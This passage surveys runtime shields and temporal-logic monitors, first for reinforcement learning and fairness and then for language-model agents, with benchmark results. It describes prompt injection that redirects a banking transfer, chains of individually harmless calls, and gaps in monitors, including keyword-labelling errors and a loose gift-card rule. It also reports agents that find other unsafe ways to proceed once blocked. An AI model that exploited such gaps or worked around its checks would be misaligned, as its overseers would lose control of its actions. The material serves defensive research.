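Blocking can enforce a safety property but not GF reply, because when the service has stopped replying, there is no wrong action to block. If a property is not a safety property, some violating trace has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes also begins a correct trace. A monitor that can only stop the system would therefore have to stop a correct trace wherever it stopped the violating one. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier report in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques* that monitors of this type can enforce at most safety properties.

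A monitor that can also hold events back and release them later can enforce more properties. For G(request → F reply), it could withhold each request and everything after it from the outside world until the reply arrives, so the released trace never ends with an unanswered request. But this does not make the service reply, and it works only for events that can be delayed, such as messages. Falcone and colleagues also describe monitors that can insert and suppress events. With finitely many control states and unlimited memory, these can enforce properties whose satisfying traces have infinitely many correct prefixes, which includes G(request → F reply). However, the monitor must be able to produce the events it inserts. A shield can make a scheduler run client B's request, but it cannot produce a reply that depends on a crashed database.

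A bound on the wait turns the requirement into a safety property, and the game construction can then enforce it. Suppose a service answers one of three clients, A, B and C, at each step. All three always have a request pending, and none may wait more than two steps in a row. If the service answers A twice at the start, B and C have both waited two steps, and it can answer only one of them next. The shield therefore blocks the second answer to A, before anyone has waited too long. From then on it forces a fixed rotation among the clients. A larger bound would leave a learned scheduler more choice.

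Without a bound, a shield can at least keep the event possible. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, construct shields that block every action that would leave the system without a guaranteed way to reach its goals. They note that this does not force the system to reach them. On the grid, the robot can reach the goal from every winning cell, but it may stay at B1 forever.

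The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and changes the probabilities that a learned policy often outputs for each action, shifting some probability towards actions that make progress. If the robot's policy makes staying at B1 most likely, the shield raises the probability of "right", and the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, though possibly after a very long time. An operator can change the strength of the shift during operation, for example to send a robot to its charger when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that, if every winning state can be reached from every other, a small enough shift brings the expected reward arbitrarily close to the unshielded optimum.

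### Fairness shields

Shields can also enforce group fairness. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) place a shield between a learned decision-maker and the people it decides about. For each person, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. It keeps the gap between the groups within a limit after a fixed number T of decisions on every run, whereas earlier methods achieve fairness only on average. A solution always exists for demographic parity, since the shield could reject everyone.

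To avoid such solutions, the shield minimises the expected cost of its interventions. It computes values backwards from the end of the decision sequence. A complete sequence has value zero if the gap is within the limit and infinity otherwise. The value of an incomplete sequence is the lowest expected cost of completing it. For each new person, the shield compares the value after keeping the recommendation with the value after changing it plus the cost of the change, and chooses the option with the lower number.

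Suppose a lender will make ten decisions, after which the approval rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 20 percentage points. After eight decisions, it has approved four of A's five applicants and two of B's three. The ninth applicant is from B, and the lender recommends rejection. Changing a decision carries a penalty of 1. The last applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and the lender approves 80% of A's applicants and 50% of B's.

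- If the shield keeps the rejection, B has two approvals out of four. To end within the limit, it must then reject the last applicant if that person is from A, or approve them if they are from B. The chance that this requires a change is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the expected cost is 0.65.
- If the shield approves the applicant, B has three approvals out of four. The gap then stays within the limit whatever happens last, and the total cost is 1.

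The shield therefore keeps the rejection. If the applicant were borderline and changing the decision had a cost of only 0.5, the shield would approve them. A drawback of the method is that the last applicant from A may be rejected only because of their group and their place in the queue, while an identical applicant a day earlier would have been approved.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with T, but the value depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has approved. For T = 100, Cano and colleagues computed a shield for demographic parity in about one second, using about 30 megabytes of memory. They tested shields on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, with several learning algorithms. Unshielded models broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while shielded models never broke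 it.

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the fairness metric. With a limit of ten points, accuracy fell by less than nine percentage points in every test of demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the loss ranged from under two points to about 60, and exceeded 50 when the German Credit data were divided by gender. Cano and colleagues describe the loss as small in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the equal opportunity results.

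### Fairness in every period

A regulator may check the record every quarter, including all decisions since the start. Simply repeating the same shield each quarter can fail. Suppose one period has one applicant from A and 49 from B, all rejected, and the next has 49 from A and one from B, all approved. The gap is zero in each period, but overall the lender has approved 98% of A's applicants and 2% of B's. Cano and colleagues compare three designs, each with its own condition for a guarantee:

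- *Static-Fair* repeats one shield. The guarantee requires equal numbers of relevant applicants from both groups in every period.
- *Static-BW* keeps each group's approval rate within fixed bounds in every period, such as 50% to 60%. Rates over several periods are weighted averages of these, so they stay within the bounds too. For bounds ten points apart, each group needs at least ten applicants per period, because with two applicants, for example, the only possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100%.
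- *Dynamic* computes a new shield at the start of each period from the whole history. Both groups need enough applicants in total for the shield to be able to correct the gap.

If their conditions fail, Static-BW and Dynamic shields may stop intervening. The table shows the results over ten periods of 50 decisions.

| Metric | Design | Condition held | Fairness held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% |
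| Demographic parity | Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Demographic parity | Dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-Fair | 0% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-BW | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Equal opportunity | Dynamic | 49.8% | 100% |

The Dynamic shield did best, although for equal opportunity its condition held only half the time, so part of that success is not covered by a proof. For demographic parity it also lost the least accuracy, at most 2.1 points, compared with 6 to 12 for Static-BW. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues acknowledge that periodic guarantees for group fairness hold only with some probability, which depends on who applies.

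A shield that minimises interventions tends to keep the gap just inside the limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) sets two targets: a range that is tolerable at any time and a narrower one for the long run. Its *energy shield* changes decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the distance from a chosen value. Suppose a platform should show advertisements from companies A and B equally often, but its algorithm picks A 65% of the time. If the shield replaces about 23% of A's advertisements when the shares are equal, A's long-run share settles at 50%. The shield then changes 15% of all decisions, the lowest rate that can produce an equal split.

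The long-run guarantee holds with probability 1 if the algorithm's own rate never changes. The guarantee for any particular moment is weaker. With a tolerance of ten points either way, the published formula gives 95% confidence only after about 11,800 decisions, though an exact calculation for the early decisions can give a better figure. Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two earlier designs on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 decisions per run.

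| Shield | Average final gap | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The Dynamic shield made far fewer changes because it only had to keep the gap to at most 15 points, which it did on average. An owner who is content with a gap of that size has little reason to use the energy shield.

### A wrong model of the environment

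A shield for a physical system can allow unsafe actions if its model is wrong. Suppose T1 on the grid is also icy, but the model leaves this out. The shield then allows the robot to move up from B1, and the robot may slide from T1 into the pit. Once the slide starts, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues offers no protection, because it treats any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the system and allows every action from then on. A separate monitor that checks the model can at least raise an alarm. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the environment.

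Georgescu and colleagues try to repair the model during operation. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the system pauses the policy, and a learning program weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If no shield can meet the requirements under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the requirements too. In tests on the mine pump and the video game Seaquest, policies with these shields obeyed their specifications perfectly and earned close to the maximum reward. But when high water and methane occur together, one of the two requirements has to be weakened, and logic alone cannot determine whether a flood or an explosion is worse, so the mine's owner should decide that before the pump goes into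 service.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns a model of the environment and updates it as new data arrive. The policy sometimes has to try a blocked action to find out whether it is really dangerous, so learning the model involves a trade-off between safety and exploration.

Fairness shields are less sensitive to a wrong forecast because they need the distribution of future applicants only to keep interventions to a minimum. If the forecast is wrong, the shield may intervene more than necessary, but the fairness gap at the fixed horizon is still within the limit.

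### Lost performance

In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded policies earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones, despite having fewer actions available, and usually learned faster because they wasted no time on crashes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results on slippery grids with lava. The shielded policies earned high rewards early, with few violations, while the unshielded policy also reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where several agents move at once, the best combinations had no collisions and still reached their targets at a high rate.

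In most of these tasks, an accident also ruins the score, so safe behavior largely coincides with high reward. A shield reduces reward more when the best route is slightly risky, because a worst-case shield blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. The shields in the lava experiment instead compute the risk of each action and block those above a limit, such as 0.1%. If the robot on the eight-cell grid slides only 1% of the time and tries to leave the ice at every step, a short visit to T2 ends in the pit with probability 1 in 10,000. Such a shield could allow the visit, but the limit applies to each choice separately, and a thousand visits would carry a total risk of almost 10%.

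### A policy that relies on its shield

A policy that trains with a shield may never learn to be safe by itself. Suppose a post-shield on the grid replaces "up" at B2 with "right", and the policy receives the usual reward for the step. The policy then learns that "up" is as good as "right", and the robot walks onto the ice if someone removes the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider training with and without a penalty for unsafe actions that the shield replaces. Without a penalty, the final policy can include unsafe actions, and even with one, there is no guarantee that the policy will always avoid them. They conclude that the shield has to stay active after training in both cases. A penalty can also reduce performance, and in one of their grid worlds only a version without penalties found the best route. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents it as an advantage that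 a shielded policy need not learn how to avoid an adversary, because training can then focus on the task.

The policy is then safe only while the shield works, which makes the fourth of Ferrando's conditions critical. An operator can measure this dependence by running the policy in a simulator without its shield, or by counting how often a post-shield replaces an action. A pre-shield gives no such count, because the policy chooses only from the allowed actions. Adding a post-shield to a trained policy avoids the dependence at first, but the problem returns if the developer later retrains the policy on data recorded with the shield in place.

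## Temporal monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and acts through *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as reading a mailbox, looking up an order or sending money. At each turn the model produces either text for the user or a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent's trace consists of the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. It does not include the model's internal reasoning.

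Engineers still have to decide what counts as one step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace and attaches the tool's result to that position when it arrives. "Next" then means the agent's next action. If results had their own positions, a rule requiring a confirmation immediately after each refund would always fail, because the refund's result would come between them.

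### What a single call does not show

Many safeguards for agents check one tool call at a time, for example by blocking transfers above a limit or asking the user before deleting a file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes two runs of a banking agent that such a check cannot distinguish. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a supplier in the transaction history in the first run, and to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email in the second. The second run is an example of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read.

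A violation can also build up over several calls. In one scenario for the medical-evacuation agent of Kekatos and colleagues, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and crosses the line. Each call is permissible by itself, but the free text of the amended manifest mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not display the marking. To catch this, a monitor has to record when the aircraft received the marking, track its location and check the text of the manifest. In their simulations, a planner that ignored the policy reached a forbidden state in most missions without a shield and in none with one. When the shield refused an action, the mission still ended in a permitted way about four times in five.

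### Rules and contracts

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for rules with three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a financial transaction. The predicate is a condition, such as an amount above a threshold. The enforcement is the response when the condition holds, such as asking the user to confirm or having the model re-examine its action. Its developers implemented the language for household robots, self-driving cars and agents that run code. Some AgentSpec rules can refer to earlier events, but in rule languages of this kind, a policy about past events often needs custom code to store the relevant facts.

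A rule written in temporal logic can depend on earlier events. Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a *contract* with two formulas in LTL on finite traces, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. In their example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits the refund to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval, the guarantee fails permanently, and the monitor blocks the call. The assumption helps to assign responsibility. If a contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and it does not, the monitor reports a fault in the environment rather than in the agent.

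Contracts can also require something to happen later, such as a confirmation to the customer after every refund. Ordinary LTL uses infinite traces, so no finite prefix violates G(refund → F confirm), because the confirmation could still come. An agent's session, however, ends. When the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, sends it a list of its unmet obligations. If the agent ends the session without meeting them, the contract fails.

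ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains. Some tasks had goals that the procedure permitted, and others had goals that it forbade.

| Safeguard | Permitted goals completed | Forbidden goals blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
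| Procedure in the model's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked 45% of forbidden goals, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench suits this method well because its procedures are more precise than most companies' policies. It supplies each one as a graph of conditions with numeric thresholds, which translates almost directly into formulas.

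### One policy through Agent-C

ContrAgent checks a call once the model has written it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which can intervene while the model is still generating its next action. One of their policies says that a shop's customer-service agent must confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. For the tool that shows order details, the specification says:

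*Before any call get_order_details(o), there must be an earlier call find_user_id_by_email that succeeded and returned the ID of the owner of order o. Order o must exist.*

The trace doesn't show who owns an order, so the tool's developers supply functions that read this from the shop's database. In one test, a simulated customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. Agent-C handles the request as follows:

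1. The model generates a call to get_order_details with Sofia's order number.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner and adds the proposed call to the trace so far. It translates the result and the specification into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 searches for a continuation that satisfies the specification.
3. There is no such continuation, because nothing that happens later can put an identity check before this call. In the terms of LTL₃, the extended trace is a bad prefix.
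4. Agent-C discards the generated text back to the tool's name and makes the model generate again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. The tool never runs, so no order details leave the database.
5. The agent looks up Sofia's user ID by her email address. If the ID matches the order's owner, the same call to get_order_details now passes.

If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C stops after a fixed number of attempts and records an error message, which the model receives before its next attempt. Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver finds no answer within two minutes. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the specification, it still complies after adding a call that Agent-C releases. The proof assumes nothing else changes the tools' data in the meantime, and Ferrando's conditions for prevention also apply.

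Step 4 requires the model's probabilities for each possible next piece of text. Commercial providers do not fully expose these, so with their models Agent-C has to request a complete new call. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the open model Qwen3-8B, the agent always obeyed the policy with both, but requesting new calls lowered the share of completed tasks by three to six percentage points and raised the amount of generated text by 67% on retail tasks and 117% on airline tasks.

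### Agent-C's benchmarks and baselines

The tests use τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must help while following a written policy. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard, and an agent with no safeguard. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the policy in English. The table shows the retail results.

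| Model | Safeguard | Obeyed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Caused harm (adversarial tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
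| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agent-C also reached 100% on the airline tasks, but with Qwen3-32B the agent completed slightly fewer of them than with AgentSpec (35.8% against 38.7%). Part of Agent-C's advantage in completed tasks comes from the scoring. An unrestricted agent gets no credit for solving the customer's problem if it skips the identity check, so with Qwen3-32B it could not have scored above 37.7%. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B also took longer, averaging 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without any safeguard.

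### Conversations, messages and predictions

Some harmful behaviour involves no tool use. For example, a user may spread a forbidden request over several turns that each look harmless. TemporalGuard, a framework by Cohen and colleagues included in the survey by Kekatos and colleagues, monitors conversations with past-time LTL. It treats each turn as an event, and a rule might say that the assistant may discuss an account balance only if the customer has passed an identity check at some earlier turn. *SpecGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It derives ten LTL formulas from safety policies, known attacks and sample dialogues, and compiles them into finite-state monitors. Four of the formulas concern a single turn and six concern two adjacent turns. Rules about adjacent turns can miss a pattern interrupted by an unrelated turn, whereas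 the past-time operator "once" covers the whole conversation so far. Both methods need a component that turns free text into propositions, and any errors it makes carry over to the monitor.

When several agents exchange messages, there may be no single order of events. For example, one agent may approve a payment before another makes it by the clock, but the second agent has no record of the approval if the message hasn't arrived. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) therefore defines past-time operators over an agent's *causal past*, which contains only its own earlier events and those it could have learned of through messages. A workflow can use formulas built from these operators as conditions on an agent's choices. A proof in the proof assistant Lean shows that the monitor evaluates the formulas correctly.

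All these monitors act only when a rule has been broken or is about to be broken. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates the probability of a future violation. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour and can intervene when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Suppose a household robot has switched on a stove. At each step it switches the stove off with probability 70%, does something else in the kitchen with probability 20%, and leaves the room with the stove on with probability 10%. The probability *p* that it eventually leaves with the stove on satisfies *p* = 0.1 + 0.2*p*, which gives 12.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the stove is on, although in seven cases out of eight the robot would have switched it off anyway. ProbGuard's checks took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving. Its estimates describe the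 agent whose runs it learned from, so a new version of the language model may need a new chain.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Some agents write a complete plan before they act, so the plan can be checked before it runs. In CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, one language model writes the plan as a short Python program, while a second model without tools reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates this program into a finite-state model and uses a model checker to test temporal rules on every path through it.

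In one CaMeLoT example, a security team's agent may isolate a computer from the network only with approval. A runtime monitor would detect a missing approval only when the agent tries to isolate the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. The model checker detects it before the agent runs any tool and returns the path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes this path in plain language, and the planning model uses the description to repair the plan.

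The model checker can also confirm that every path eventually closes a ticket. But CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject a plan over a violation that could never occur. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still need a check at runtime.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Agent-C's evaluation used a policy written for each application. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Nikolaos Kekatos, Stylianos Basagiannis and colleagues asked how far five general rules would go on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

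- destructive actions, such as deleting or cancelling
- switching off a protection, such as a lock
- financial commitments, such as a transfer
- sending data outside, such as an email or an upload
- changing a device or a configuration

The rule for the first class is G ∀a (destructive(a) → once approved(a)). A script assigned each recorded call to a class, or counted it as an approval, by looking for keywords in the tool's name. No agent ran during the study. The researchers used three benchmarks:

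- **AgentDojo** tests prompt injection in four simulated settings. They used 6,680 recorded runs of GPT-4o under attack, of which 1,931 were successful attacks, and 123 ordinary runs.
- **STAC** contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful call.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 agent records that its authors labelled safe or unsafe.

The rules fired on 1,354 of the successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of the 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). In STAC they flagged the final harmful call in 347 chains (71.8%). In R-Judge they fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. The rate on unsafe records is low because most of them involve bad advice or leaked information rather than a risky type of call.

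The researchers do not consider 29.3% low enough for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. That review would still take a lot of work if attacks were rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real. The settings also differed greatly.

| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
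|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking attacks often move money, but so do many ordinary banking tasks.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, which a shield could still have blocked, and in 29.9% no rule fired. Some of the early alarms may have concerned a legitimate part of the user's task rather than the attack. In STAC, the first alarm came before the final call in only 11.8% of chains and at that call in 61.5%.

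MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu agreed with the researchers' own monitor on all 347 STAC chains, but they all read events produced by the same script, so their agreement doesn't show whether the script's labels are correct.

The script contained keyword-matching errors. The keyword "ack", meant for acknowledgements, also matched the end of "slack", so each of the 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in the run. The keyword "authorize" matched a tool that only lists authorised staff, and "transaction" matched tools that only read past transactions. Correcting the false approvals raised detection from 61.6% to 70.2% and alarms on ordinary runs from 31.7% to 32.5%. Correcting the false transactions then lowered detection to its final 70.1% and alarms on ordinary runs to their final 29.3%.

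The researchers then checked the script against 54 tools they had labelled by hand, and it labelled 47 correctly. With other reasonable labellings, the detection rate in AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the alarm rate on ordinary runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

The five rules are temporal, but their temporal conditions had almost no effect on the verdicts for these recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rule "a transfer needs an earlier approval" flags every transfer. A list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, not the logic.

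AgentDojo could not have recorded users approving proposed actions, because each run has only one user message, which states the task at the start. STAC has several user messages per chain, but a search of their text found clear permission before the harmful call in only three of the 483 chains.

In one STAC chain, the agent calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. The rule does not flag the deletion because the tool's name contains "confirm", although the name alone does not show that a person confirmed anything.

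For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to ask before changing data. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, but a benchmark that combined its kind of conversation with AgentDojo's attacks could test approval rules properly.

None of the three attack benchmarks records real timestamps either, so they cannot be used to test deadlines or expiry. The researchers propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event.

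| Fields | What a rule can use them for |
|---|---|
| timestamp | deadlines, expiry and rate limits |
| actor, tool, action | who did what |
| object, recipient | whether an approval covers this file or this payee |
| approval_id | which approval a call relies on |
| session_id | which task an event belongs to |
| source, trust_domain | where a value came from and whether to rely on it |
| state_before, state_after | what a call changed |

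Existing benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. The software that runs the agent has the other information when it calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work.

### Rules that use data and time

Using history improved the results where the recordings contained useful data. One rule flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account records. On GPT-4o's banking runs, it raised alarms on 24% of ordinary runs, compared with 44% for the general rule for financial actions, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This test had only 25 ordinary runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the rule removed the false alarm in 75 of 700. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Such rules can rely only on recorded values that untrusted text could not have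 supplied.

Xiao and colleagues got much better results from AgentDojo's recordings. ContrAgent blocked a call if its target came from a tool's output, the user had not mentioned it, and it was not among the task's legitimate targets. Over 22 models, this reduced the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly interfered with only 0.8% of ordinary tasks. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, and an operator rarely has such a list. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only distracted the agent from its task.

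Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about time. One rule lets an agent export data only if the owner consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and reported one after 48 hours as a violation. Under another rule, it reported the third adjustment of a device within six hours. These logs show that the logic can express such rules, but not how often real agents break them.

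### Perfect conformance and 70% detection

Agent-C's 100% and the replay study's 70.1% measure different things. Kamath and colleagues measured how often an agent obeyed the policy that Agent-C was enforcing. Their theorem already implies that the agent always obeys it, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The theorem implies zero harmful runs too, because they count a run as harmful only if it also breaks the policy.

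The replay study measured how often five general rules flagged attacks that AgentDojo's own tests had recorded as successful. If its monitor had blocked every call that raised an alarm, every resulting run would also have obeyed all five rules, including the 577 successful attacks that raised no alarm.

The share of tasks completed within the policy is more informative for Agent-C, because blocking alone cannot raise it. Dantas and colleagues describe another τ-bench study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80.5% on retail tasks, which is far better, although the models and safeguards differ.

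### Specifications written by language models

All these systems need formal rules, while most policies are in English. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had a language model translate a requirement into past-time LTL and then write the monitor. In some prompts, they also had it check its own output. These checks improved the results significantly, but a model that has misinterpreted a requirement may repeat the mistake when checking. Writing the monitor doesn't require a language model, since standard algorithms can build a correct one from the formula.

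The translation is the harder part. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The figures may differ for temporal logic, but in both cases the typical error is a syntactically valid translation with the wrong meaning.

CaMeLoT's introduction shows how easily a formula can differ from the policy it is meant to express. The policy requires an incident ticket to exist at every step, and requires the agent to resolve or escalate it before finishing. The formula, G(open → F closed), requires only that an open ticket eventually be closed. A plan that never opens a ticket satisfies the formula but violates the policy. A plan that escalates the ticket instead of resolving it satisfies the policy but violates the formula, unless "closed" includes escalation.

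Automatic checks can find some errors. CaMeLoT derives rules from a user's request by having a language model choose from a fixed list of requirement types, and ordinary code rejects any rule that names a nonexistent tool. Xiao and colleagues also have the model fill in templates with a fixed vocabulary, then test whether all the contracts can hold together and report the smallest conflicting sets if they can't. The test would find a conflict if one rule required the agent to email the customer at some point in every session and another forbade all email. If the first rule required an email only after a refund, the test would report no conflict, because a session without refunds satisfies both rules. Chen and colleagues' four-valued monitorability test can reveal a misplaced "always".

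A consistent formula can pass all of these checks and still differ from what the policy's author meant. Xiao and colleagues therefore translate each formula back into English for a person to review. A concrete trace may be easier to judge. Suppose a model produces two formulas for "a payment needs approval", one that requires an approval at any earlier time and one that requires an approval since the last payment. A program can search for a trace on which they differ, such as approval, payment, payment. The policy's owner then only has to decide whether the second payment is allowed.

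Contracts can also be tested on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed theirs on safe SOPBench runs from 23 models, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% for 19 models and at most 4.5% for any model. Replaying safe runs can reveal rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose.

The same limitation applies to an experiment by Kamath and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Agent-C specifications for the retail policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these specifications gave 100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed, the same as the hand-written ones. But the experiment used only the ordinary tasks, and a missing restriction may matter only when a customer tries to exploit it.

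Hand-written formulas can be too loose as well. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still score 100% for conformance.
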